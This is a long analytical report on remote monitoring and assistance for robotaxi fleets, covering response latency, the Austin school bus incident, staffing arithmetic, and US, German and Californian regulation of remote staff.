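Stops to pick up or drop off passengers accounted for 54 percent of needless interventions, compared with 22 percent for traffic lights and 17 percent for congestion. Passenger stops caused the most trouble because a forward camera doesn't show, for example, whether a passenger is still fetching a suitcase. Participants suggested adding an interior view or updating the message as the stop progressed.

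Needless handovers would matter a great deal in a robotaxi service because the cars stop so often for passengers. At Waymo's average of about 19 rides per car per day, five cars would make roughly 190 stops a day to pick up or drop off passengers. If even a small share of those stops led to needless handovers, the watcher's colleagues would spend much of their time on cars that were waiting for someone to close a door.

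### A car that is wrong but reports no problem

The car's message had the strongest effect on participants' decisions. They intervened 92 percent of the time when the message included a request for intervention, and left the car alone 94 percent of the time when it didn't.

High agreement between the watcher and the car is good if the car is right. But watchers are employed to catch the software's mistakes, and one who only repeats its judgment adds nothing.

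The 94 percent figure doesn't measure how often participants caught failures that the software didn't report. Suppose cars make 100 stops without asking for help, and six of those stops are real failures. A watcher who intervenes six times might catch all six failures, or might pick six harmless stops and miss them all. Either way, the watcher leaves the car alone in 94 percent of the stops. To tell a useful watcher from a useless one, a company needs to know what share of the unreported failures the watcher catches.

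Errors by moving cars are even more worrying. In the experiment's interface, a green border meant only that the car was moving. A robotaxi that drove past a stopped school bus would have had a green border the whole time, as would the one that made an illegal U-turn at a police checkpoint. To catch such errors, the watcher would have to disregard a reassuring signal on one picture while monitoring several others.

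Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when its confidence is low. Their results support this for a car that can detect which state it is in. A car that misreads a scene with high confidence would send the confirmation when the supervisor most needed a warning. The Waymo car that drove into a Denver farmers market would probably have sent one.

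A better safeguard is a warning that doesn't depend on the driving software's judgment. Rudin and colleagues recommend several separate routes by which an alarm can reach staff, and occasional checks in which a person looks at each car even when nothing seems wrong. Airline pilots check their autopilots in much the same way. A car could also report every swerve and hard stop immediately, whether or not its software considered the maneuver correct. This would cause some false alarms, since braking hard is sometimes right, but the watcher would know which car to look at.

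Companies could directly measure what share of failures a watcher notices by adding recordings of past failures to the watcher's screen as though they were live cars, with no alert. This endangers nobody as long as the recordings don't replace the video from a real car. A regulator that wants proof that remote monitoring works should ask for this figure, broken down by hour of the shift.

### How far a car travels before the watcher can stop it

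Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a robotaxi traveling at 30 mph while the remote watcher is looking at that car's video. The video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the control room, during which the car moves 3.4 meters. The watcher takes 1.5 seconds to notice the pedestrian, decide to stop the car and press the button, and the car covers another 20 meters. The command takes 250 milliseconds to travel back. By the time the brakes engage, the car has gone about 27 meters.

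If the pedestrian is 35 meters ahead, the half-second delay means the car hits them at about 13 mph, even with a fully alert remote monitor and hard braking on a dry road. An equally quick monitor in the driver's seat would have stopped the car about 5 meters short of the pedestrian.

Someone responsible for several cars will often be looking at another car when one gets into trouble. Suppose they look at each picture for two seconds in turn and nothing draws their eyes to the car in trouble. The table gives the average wait before they look at the right picture and the distance the car travels before braking starts, including the 27 meters.

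| Cars watched | Average wait | Average distance before braking at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 27 m |
| 3 | 1.3 seconds | 45 m |
| 5 | 3.2 seconds | 70 m |
| 7 | 5.1 seconds | 96 m |
| 9 | 7.1 seconds | 122 m |

Real people don't scan this evenly, and sudden movement at the edge of their vision may attract their attention. But even with three cars instead of nine, 45 meters is still too far when a pedestrian is 35 meters away. The figures also exclude any extra time the watcher needs to understand the new picture.

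An experiment with a real vehicle suggests that this extra time can be long. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) describes a study of remote drivers who supervised an automated truck over a 5G mobile network. When a reading task had distracted them, they reacted an average of 5.3 seconds more slowly to the need to intervene and took 4.2 seconds longer to decide what to do.

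At 30 mph, a car travels another 71 meters in 5.3 seconds. Although reading isn't the same as watching another car, a watcher studying a message from one car is probably about as disengaged from the others. A review that Rudin and colleagues cite found that people sitting in the vehicle took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over after a warning. Using a handheld device added 1.3 seconds. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but both show that being at the controls doesn't help much if a person isn't paying attention.

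### Which dangers a remote watcher can address

Remote monitoring is best at finding cars that have already stopped. A response time of 13 seconds is far too long to prevent a collision, but a robotaxi might block a fire engine for much longer than that. A watcher can also notice that a car supposedly waiting in traffic is stuck behind a parked truck, and pass the car to a colleague before a queue builds up.

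A person watching several cars can also notice patterns that nobody inside a single car could see. If two robotaxis get stuck on the same flooded street, that person can mark the street as an area to avoid, which can keep other cars from getting stuck there. Because the cars run nearly the same software, a mistake by one suggests that the others may make it too.

The watcher also has a chance to catch strange behavior that lasts a while, such as a car circling a block or repeatedly braking for nothing, because it is safe to take several seconds to notice. The school bus is a borderline case. The watcher might see it in time if a map or an automatic warning pointed to that car, but someone scanning five pictures could easily look too late.

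A remote watcher can almost never react in time to a sudden swerve or a pedestrian who steps out at the last moment, so the car has to handle these itself, with its driving software or a separate emergency braking system. In *Investigating levels of remote operation in high-level on-road autonomous vehicles*, Parr, Harvey and colleagues (2024) also consider a remote operator unlikely to make a meaningful difference in the first moments after a collision. In their view, the operator has time to understand the scene because the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

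Remote monitoring also fails if the connection fails. Rudin and colleagues recommend using more than one mobile network, or a satellite link as a backup, and sending only basic readings when the signal is weak. With only those readings, the watcher would know where a car was but might not see a firefighter standing in front of it. A large crowd can overload the mobile network, so a watcher may lose the video just when several robotaxis are stuck among pedestrians.

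## Remote assistance and remote driving when a car needs help

When a robotaxi needs help, its software usually sends a request. Sometimes someone in a control room finds the car stuck instead, and a colleague has to get it moving. In both cases the person helping has to give the right answer, but a request also depends on the software detecting that it needs help.

### The work of a Waymo agent

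Some requests have little to do with driving. In its letter to Markey, Waymo mentions checking whether a car is clean and whether anyone is still in it. For other requests, agents suggest paths around obstacles. Each agent's account gives access only to the tools for requests that the agent is certified to handle.

A remote agent can respond to a car's request for help with a fact or a suggested path. Waymo says it checks every software release to confirm that the car refuses unsafe paths. For facts, it says only that the car can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate."

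The median one-way delay between a car and Waymo's remote centers is about 150 milliseconds for centers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures cover only transmission. An overseas agent adds about a fifth of a second to an exchange that already takes seconds, which hardly matters if the car is standing still. Waymo gave Markey no figure for the longest delays, which a median doesn't show. Waymo says its agents must escalate a case when the delay grows.

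About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where outside vendors manage them under Waymo's supervision. These agents need a Philippine driver's license, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive.

The collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows what remote staff can do after a crash. The car braked by itself and stopped in the traffic lane. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police came. The agent could not have prevented the collision, and Waymo says it doesn't design its cars' requests for help to prevent collisions.

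Waymo scores its agents on the accuracy and speed of their answers. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain before handling live requests again. Scoring speed makes sense when a car is blocking a lane, but it could also push agents to answer before looking properly.

### How the other companies compare

Most of the other developers describe much the same arrangement. The table combines their letters with figures they later gave to Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

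| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Can remote staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car to staff; 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
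| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the U.S.; 250 ms abroad | No, but it has a 2 mph tool for leaving a traffic lane |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Companies also differ in what their staff can see and hear. Zoox's staff get sound as well as images from the car. Motional's staff see only the outside of the car, which protects passengers' privacy but means the staff can't check whether someone is still climbing out.

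Motional's letter contains one of the few figures on why cars need help. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6 percent. The company credits better software for changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. That is plausible, but Motional doesn't publish the total number of interactions, so the share could also have fallen because the cars needed far more help with everything else and just as much with obstacles.

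Tesla is the real exception, because its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort. The company says in one part of its letter that the car must be moving at 2 mph or less before staff take the controls, and in another that it must be stationary. The car also checks the connection quality and the health of its own systems before it accepts commands.

Tesla's reason for allowing this is good, because a remote driver can move a badly placed car without waiting for a technician. A car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, so most collisions would be minor.

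A slow car can still hit things. If the delay were 300 milliseconds each way and a remote driver took 1.5 seconds to react, a car moving at 10 mph would travel more than nine meters, roughly two car lengths, before the brakes engaged. About 2.7 meters of that would be during the two transmissions and 6.7 meters during the driver's reaction time. Remote operators have already driven Tesla robotaxis into a metal fence and a construction barricade. The safeguards in Tesla's letter limit speed and acceleration, but Tesla doesn't promise there that the car will block a remote command to drive into an obstacle.

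### The Markey findings

Markey's office published its findings on March 31, 2026. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff help their vehicles or how often that help changes what the vehicle does. May Mobility argued that companies measure these sessions differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo said its figures would give competitors insight into its engineering, and added that a raw count means little because the software resolves most questions before a person answers.

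Waymo's objection to the raw count has merit, because a cautious car that requests a second opinion whenever it has some doubt will have a higher count than a reckless one that never does. Koopman warns that counting requests works against safety if a company is under pressure to keep the number low. Publishing the count alone could create that pressure. But the objection doesn't apply to the share of answers that changed the car's plan, or to the share that were wrong. A regulator would learn more from those figures, and companies that record and audit these sessions could presumably produce them.

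The office found that each company appears to have set its own limit on delays. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has established a limit for remote assistance. The distinction between driving and assistance weakens its criticism of Motional and Zoox, whose staff can't drive the cars. Tesla has the most to explain because only its staff take over the driving, but it gave no figure.

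Working conditions also vary widely. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

The finding about Waymo's overseas agents attracted the most attention. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad, and the only one where a large share of remote staff have no American license. Motional exempts a few people who can't get a license because of a physical disability. Markey's office argues that a foreign license doesn't show that someone knows American road rules. That is true, but Waymo could address this by requiring its Philippine agents to pass an American written test. Oversight is a harder problem, because an American regulator can't easily inspect a control room in the Philippines or compel its staff to testify.

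### What Congress has proposed

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on the same day that he was writing a bill on remote staff. The bill would set standards for their location, qualifications and connection delay, and would require companies to report on their work. The announcement gave no numbers for any of these. Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate. In his letter to the agency (Markey, 2026), he accepted that remote staff are an "important redundancy mechanism," so he aims to regulate the work rather than end it.

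Donnelly adds in *Remote assistance operators* that the proposed legislation would limit how many vehicles one person can oversee and require a local driver's license. His personal blog is weak evidence of what a bill contains, and it is unclear whether Markey has formally introduced one.

Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reports that a separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require all remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers for driverless operations to be in the United States. Its remote-work provisions appear to concern trucks, and it had not become law by May 2026. When Markey (2026) wrote to Waymo in February 2026, Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the country.

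A location rule would not have prevented the best-documented mistake by a remote agent, though it would be easy to write and fairly easy to check.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction, with a turning lane and no barrier between them, so oncoming drivers also had to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

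An empty Waymo car was approaching in the left eastbound lane. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes what followed:

1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other vehicles drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
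4. A fourth vehicle passed, this time in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No."
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles broke the law, five of them driven by people. The software at first did better than those drivers, because it stopped the car and kept it stopped until a person gave it incorrect information.

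The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered no. The agent may have had a poor image, misread the question, or thought the bus was inactive because other cars were driving past it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American license or was seeing outdated images because of a slow connection. The agent's location makes the first explanation unlikely. The second is also unlikely, because a delay of a fraction of a second matters little when a bus is stopped with its lights flashing.

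### Why the car accepted a wrong answer

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. The Austin case shows that they do not always do so, and the reason applies to many situations besides those involving school buses.

A car can reject bad advice from a remote agent least reliably when it really needs the help. When it waits for a cyclist instead of following a suggested path, it has its own evidence that the advice is bad. In Austin, the software requested help because its own evidence had not settled whether the bus was active, so it had little to check the agent's answer against.

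Koopman describes an earlier case in San Francisco in which a remote agent also gave a Waymo car the state of a signal rather than a path, telling it that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection, which led to a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way, but nobody was seriously injured.

The companies' claim is more believable if it covers only collisions. The Austin car would presumably have braked for a child it detected in the road, whatever the agent had said. Zoox's assurance is roughly of this kind, saying that its car won't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk." But passing a stopped school bus is dangerous because a child may step out from where neither the car nor the agent can see, and by the time the sensors detect the child, it may be too late to brake.

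A company could reduce this risk by considering how much harm each possible mistake could do. If an agent wrongly says that the bus is active, the car waits slightly longer than necessary, but if the agent wrongly says that it isn't, the car may hit a child. The software could therefore keep the car stopped after one agent says "yes" but require two agents to say "no" before letting it move. If each agent were wrong once in 200 answers and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong once in 40,000. In practice, they would look at the same image and often make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still be worthwhile for the few questions on which a wrong answer could kill someone.

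### Is a remote agent a driver?

In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman describes a spectrum of roles rather than a clean division between driving and assisting. For now, he would call any remote assistance that involves moving the vehicle "driving". In his view, anyone whose input directly causes a crash is in some sense a driver. He asks who else could be responsible when a car enters an intersection on a red light because someone said the light was green.

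Waymo says that its agents give advice and never control the car. Its head of operations, a former naval aviator, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a whole flight, while a Waymo agent answers one question and moves on. This shows that agents do little monitoring, but not how much depends on a single answer.

Waymo also cites a 2025 audit by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which visited one of its remote centers, examined training and daily work, and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The audit also considered whether the work counted as assistance or as driving, under a definition written by an industry consortium in an effort led by Aurora. Confirming that a job fits this definition does not show that the people doing it seldom make mistakes.

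Koopman's test is too broad if taken literally. A passenger who tells a taxi driver that the light is green hasn't become the driver, because the driver is still supposed to check the light. The same reasoning supports Waymo when an agent suggests a path that the car can check. It is much less convincing for the Austin bus, where the decision that mattered was whether the law required the car to stay stopped. The remote agent effectively made that decision, which a human driver would have made in an ordinary car.

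A rule on training, licensing or fatigue could avoid the argument over labels by covering anyone whose answer can set a stopped car moving.

Calling agents drivers might suggest that they should pay for the damage, which Koopman opposes. He says that blaming "semi-disposable remote assistants" would do little for road safety, especially if they live outside the jurisdiction where the crash happened. Bryant Walker Smith, one of the law professors who wrote *Regulating Robotaxis*, would hold the companies responsible. CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* reports that he told a Senate committee that the companies that develop and deploy the cars "are the drivers." This seems the better rule, because the company chooses the questions, trains the people who answer them and decides what the car does with the answers. An injured person also wouldn't have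 to find out whether the agent worked for Waymo or one of its vendors.

### When the car doesn't ask

Remote assistance can't correct an error if the software never sends a request. Koopman argues that many robotaxi incidents happen for this reason. His example is freshly poured concrete, which cars from two companies have driven into because the markings around it didn't resemble their training data closely enough. Machine learning systems are often most confident in situations they wrongly treat as familiar.

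The Austin car sent a question, but it is unclear how many of the others did. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to correct software that could let them pass a bus after slowing or stopping. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had finished installing the fix. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another violation on March 25, and on November 9 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

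Better agents would reduce errors only in the cases sent to them. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses. In 50 cases the software is unsure and sends a question to an agent, and agents wrongly clear the car 2 percent of the time, causing one illegal pass. In the other 950 cases the software is confident, but it is wrong 1 percent of the time, causing nine or ten more. Perfect agents would prevent only about a tenth of the violations. The rates are invented, but the same would be true of any fleet whose software is usually confident and occasionally wrong.

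A company can program its cars to request help at a lower level of doubt. This will catch more errors, but it requires more staff and makes passengers wait more often. It can also introduce new errors if the software is right but accepts a remote agent's wrong answer. The extra requests are safest if the car treats doubt from either the software or the agent as a reason to stay where it is.

The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 started to pull over without waiting for remote help. Waymo says an alert about a possible collision should reach its staff in about 100 milliseconds, but that the car will pull over whether or not anyone confirms it. Pulling over is usually right, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. But if someone is underneath the car, remote staff need time to look before it moves. A company could have the car stay still after any collision with a pedestrian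 until someone has checked, though it would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily.

Some precautions don't depend on the car detecting anything. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were on the road. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused, arguing that its cars safely meet thousands of school buses every week and handle them better than human drivers do. With a pause during those hours, Waymo would have given fewer rides on school days, but the precaution would have worked even when the software made a wrong decision with high confidence.

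### Germany's Technical Supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, and the act requires each vehicle to have a Technical Supervisor. This person can switch off the automated driving from outside the car and approve maneuvers that the car proposes. One person may supervise several cars, and the law doesn't require anyone to watch them continuously.

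If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to get around a parked truck, the law requires it to first put itself in a minimal risk condition. It must then propose a maneuver and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the maneuver only if the data are good enough and the maneuver wouldn't endanger anyone. The car must also check any maneuver that the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would put people at risk.

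In the United States, the companies describe their cars' ability to refuse dangerous advice as a product feature. Germany requires this ability before a car can go on the road, so the authority that approves the car can demand evidence that it works.

The supervisor must also switch off the automated driving without delay when the car signals that this is necessary, respond to the car's reports about its technical condition, and contact the passengers when the car has put itself in a minimal risk condition. A Waymo agent who answers a question and returns to the pool has no comparable continuing responsibility for the car, although the company's Event Response Team does some of the same work.

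Liability rests mainly with the vehicle's registered keeper, usually the company that runs the service. The keeper must compensate anyone the car injures, even if nobody was at fault, and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor. A careless supervisor can still be personally liable under the ordinary law of negligence. An injured person can claim from the keeper without proving whether the software or the supervisor made the mistake. Smith recommends a similar approach for the United States.

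The German rules would not necessarily have prevented the illegal pass in Austin. The car must refuse a maneuver that would endanger people, but it might have allowed this one if it detected no child in its path. The supervisor has to approve a maneuver or switch off the automation only after the car sends a signal. If the software classifies a school bus with high confidence as an ordinary parked vehicle, the car sends no signal, and a supervisor in Germany would have no more reason to look than an agent in Michigan.

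## How many people a fleet needs on duty

A car that needs a remote agent has to wait if they are all busy. The wait depends on how often cars request help, how long each request takes and how many agents are on shift. Of these three, Waymo has published a figure only for the number of agents on shift.

### What the 1:43 ratio leaves out

Waymo's figures for February 2026 give about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent per 43 cars. But the 3,000 cars are the whole fleet, including any that are charging, under repair or parked for lack of customers. The Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on remote staff, points out that nobody outside the company knows how many of the cars are operating at a given time. The 70 agents also include the Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 answer ordinary requests.

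Waymo's cars together drive four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour averaged over day and night. If each car on the road averages 15 mph, including stops, roughly 1,600 are driving at an average moment, or about 23 for each agent. There would be 34 cars per agent at an average of 10 mph and 17 at 20 mph. More cars are presumably out on a Saturday evening than at dawn on a Tuesday, but Waymo doesn't say whether more agents are on duty then too.

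Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, the ratio would have fallen to about one agent for every 57 cars in the fleet.

The number on duty is also much smaller than the number employed. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Seventy desks take about 300 people, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

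### The arithmetic of an ordinary hour

The average number of people busy at once equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each request takes. Queueing theorists call this Little's law.

Suppose each of 3,000 cars requests help once every two hours and each request takes one minute. That makes 1,500 requests an hour, or 1,500 minutes of work, which keeps 25 people busy on average. These values are invented, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. If requests came four times as often, they would require 100 people on average, and a staff of 70 would fall further behind every hour.

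A company needs more people on duty than the average workload requires, because requests bunch up by chance. With exactly 25 people, the queue would grow indefinitely, since agents can't make up the time they spend idle in quiet moments. A formula that the Danish engineer Agner Erlang developed for telephone exchanges gives the waiting times if requests arrive independently and vary in length around the one-minute average.

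| People on duty | Share of requests that wait | Average wait across all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78 percent | 47 seconds |
| 30 | 25 percent | 3 seconds |
| 35 | 4 percent | 0.2 seconds |
| 40 | 0.4 percent | Less than 0.1 seconds |

Having ten more people on duty than the average load requires almost eliminates waiting, and another hundred would make almost no further difference. On these assumptions, Waymo's 70 agents would be plenty for an ordinary hour.

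By the same formula, the ratio of people to cars depends on fleet size, so no single ratio suits every company. If fewer than 5 percent of requests are to wait, a fleet of 30 cars needs two people, or 1:15. A fleet of 300 needs six, or 1:50, and a fleet of 3,000 needs 35, or about 1:86. Larger fleets need fewer people per car because one car's busy moment tends to coincide with another's quiet one. A small company's software is probably also less mature, which would widen the difference.

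### When half the fleet asks at once

The formula stops working when the cars need help for the same reason. Suppose an event causes 1,500 of the 3,000 cars to request help at once, and each request takes two minutes because the situation is unfamiliar. That creates 3,000 minutes of work, which would take 70 agents about 43 minutes and 600 agents five minutes.

| Staffing ratio | People on duty for 3,000 cars | Share of them busy in an ordinary hour | Time to clear 1,500 simultaneous requests |
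|---|---|---|---|
| 1:43 | 70 | 36 percent | 43 minutes |
| 1:30 | 100 | 25 percent | 30 minutes |
| 1:5 | 600 | 4 percent | 5 minutes |
| 1:3 | 1,000 | 2.5 percent | 3 minutes |

The real delay would be longer, because the other 1,500 cars would still need help with ordinary problems. At the usual rate, their requests would occupy 12 or 13 of the 70 agents and lengthen the delay from 43 minutes to about 52.

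A ratio of 1:5 would therefore make a large difference in a surge, but at any moment on an ordinary day about 575 of the 600 people would have nothing to do. Each person would also get little practice, handling only two or three one-minute requests an hour.

If the cars are all stuck for one reason, the company could instead reduce the work by having an agent answer the same question for 20 of them at a time. The 1,500 requests would become 75 decisions, which 70 people could finish in a few minutes. But a wrong answer would send 20 cars the wrong way, so this suits questions such as "is the power out in this district?" better than questions about whether a particular street is clear.

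### Requests that arrive in batches

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) presents a queueing model for requests that arrive many at a time. Its main example is a single car that asks many people for help at once. In a proposed method called look-ahead assistance, a car approaching an uncertain situation sends its data to the control center, where a computer simulates several ways the situation could unfold. Different people decide what the car should do in each simulated future, and several may judge the same one as a check. The car then has an answer ready for whichever of these futures occurs.

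Waymo describes a simpler arrangement, in which one agent answers one request. But the model works for any batch, and Daw and colleagues mention bursts of requests and groups of cars driving close together as other causes of batches.

One free agent is enough to prevent a wait when requests arrive singly, but not when they arrive in batches. If 25 of 70 agents are busy when 60 requests arrive together, 45 requests get an answer immediately and 15 wait. Daw and colleagues therefore calculate both the probability that every agent is busy when a batch arrives and the probability that the batch is larger than the number of free agents. A regulator should ask about the second probability, because a company could truthfully report that an agent was almost always available while many of its cars sat in a queue.

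Daw and colleagues also prove that, as batches grow large, the queue behaves like the water behind a dam, which rises suddenly with each storm and drains between storms. A fleet therefore needs enough people on duty to handle its largest batches of requests, and the average number of requests is a poor guide to how many that is.

The effect is large even for moderate batches. The earlier fleet keeps 25 people busy on average, and we assume for simplicity that the company always has enough agents. If requests arrive singly, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 5. If the same number of requests per hour arrive in groups of 10, the standard deviation is about 12, and in groups of 50 it is about 25. A company that staffed for the average plus two standard deviations would need 35, 48 or 75 people respectively.

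That rule of thumb can fail when batches are large and infrequent. Daw and colleagues warn that the usual bell-curve approximation may misjudge the rare extremes, which matter most here.

They conclude that, even with the technology of the time, a remote center needs far fewer people than a fleet with a safety driver in each car. Waymo's later staffing supports this. But the calculations relied partly on California's 2018 disengagement reports, which came from test cars, and a test car's disengagements aren't the same as a robotaxi's requests for advice. The comparison also covers only the number of staff, not how many of the software's errors they catch.

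### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power across San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. According to the Assembly Transportation Committee, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets.

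The figure of 1,593 counts stops, not cars, so a car that stopped at five dark intersections could account for five of them. Later accounts soon confused the two. The Senate Transportation Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) describes more than a thousand Waymo cars freezing, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) describes "thousands" stalling, although Waymo's entire national fleet was only 3,000 two months later. Still, 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each add up to more than 53 hours.

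Waymo said after the outage that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The outage caused a surge of these requests, like the one in the earlier example, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting in the road. Unless Waymo reserves agents for each city, the backlog in San Francisco could also have delayed help for a car in Phoenix.

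The delay in answering dispatchers' calls was a separate and less excusable failure. If all 31 calls had come within three hours and each had taken 10 minutes, they would have kept fewer than two people busy on average. A handful of staff with no other duties could have answered them promptly. The 53-minute hold therefore had more to do with how the company assigned its people than with how many it had.

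The city's transportation authority had already complained to state regulators in January 2023 that driverless cars were blocking lanes for anywhere from minutes to hours. It suspected that only a fraction of the stops were reported to it, because most happened late at night when few people were around to notice.

### A ratio that shrank and disappeared

The blackout became the main argument for Senate Bill 1246, which state senator Dave Cortese introduced in California in 2026. SEIU California, a service workers' union, sponsored the bill. It originally set a fixed staffing ratio, but the version that became law did not.

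| Version | Remote staff to cars | Local incident technicians |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | At least 1:3 at all times | On the scene within 10 minutes |
| May 2026 | At least 1:5 at all times | Within 20 minutes in 90 percent of cases, then a limit for the motor vehicle department to set |
| July 2026 | No ratio | Immediate dispatch, with guidelines on arrival times |
| Signed, September 30, 2026 | No ratio | Immediate dispatch, with guidelines on arrival times |

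The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) shows that Cortese himself proposed changing the required ratio of staff to cars from 1:3 to 1:5. For a fleet of 3,000 cars, the change would have cut the required staff from 1,000 to 600. The bill no longer included the ratio when the Assembly Communications and Conveyance Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) was written for a hearing on July 1.

SEIU argued that the blackout had shown that neither the companies' operations nor the state's rules were adequate for the number of cars already on the road. It also argued that companies replacing American drivers should at least put the new remote jobs in the United States. Cortese said in *No Driver, No Oversight?*, a statement from his office, that "the pace of deployment is outstripping the pace of oversight." Elsewhere he objected that remote staff are responsible for dozens of cars at a time,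 a description that fits a remote monitor better than a Waymo agent.

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted legislators to leave staffing ratios out of the law and see how a new rule on answering emergency calls worked. That rule covers only calls from officials, so it doesn't help a car whose own request is waiting in a queue.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, makes the better objection that the ratio treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike and did not account for requests per hour, trip or mile. The staffing arithmetic supports this, since one fleet of 3,000 cars could need 25 people and another of the same size could need 250, depending on their software, while the bill would have required 600 for each.

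The Assembly Transportation Committee recommended removing the ratio because it would stay fixed in law while the cars improved. The committee also considered the proposed $5,000 penalty for breaking the ratio too harsh for a new industry. The first reason is sound, but it is an equally good reason to let the motor vehicle department revise the ratio each year, an option the committee doesn't discuss.

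### Where the number five came from

Committee staff in both chambers based their discussion of how many cars one person should monitor on Bogg and Birrell's Coventry experiment, in which people monitored best when watching five to seven cars. The Senate Transportation Committee acknowledged that there was no agreed ideal number.

But those participants only watched, whereas Waymo's agents resolve requests instead of watching, so the experiment can't show how many agents a fleet needs. To work that out, a legislator would need to know how many requests there are and how long each one takes.

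The experiment supports the original 1:3 ratio even less, because participants with only three cars started handing over cars that didn't need help. The Assembly Transportation Committee made a different mistake when it wrote that the research suggests higher ratios "are still safe," because the experiment didn't measure safety.

The reported terms of the bill didn't require people to watch the cars, though a legislator could reasonably want that. A company could have met the 1:5 ratio by having 600 people wait for requests in a control center. If it had assigned those people to watch the cars, it would still have needed others to help the cars they flagged.

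It is also unclear which cars would have counted. An unused definition, apparently left over from the earlier versions, describes a passenger service vehicle as one "operating without a human driver." If that excluded parked cars, Waymo might have needed about 320 people on average rather than 600, based on the earlier estimate of 1,600 cars driving. A city would then have needed live data from the company to check compliance, making a simple ratio much less appealing.

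### What the signed law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and its requirements take effect on July 1, 2028. Instead of setting a ratio, the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires companies to have enough remote staff to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested." They must also have enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in their own planning.

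The law doesn't define "immediately." If it meant within 30 seconds, a company facing 1,500 simultaneous two-minute requests would need 1,500 people, since nobody could finish one request in time to start another. No company will employ that many, so a more realistic way to comply is to build cars that don't all need help at once. Encouraging companies to do this may be the rule's most useful effect. The only exception is for mobile network failures beyond the company's control, so a blackout alone wouldn't excuse a company, but one that also took down the network might.

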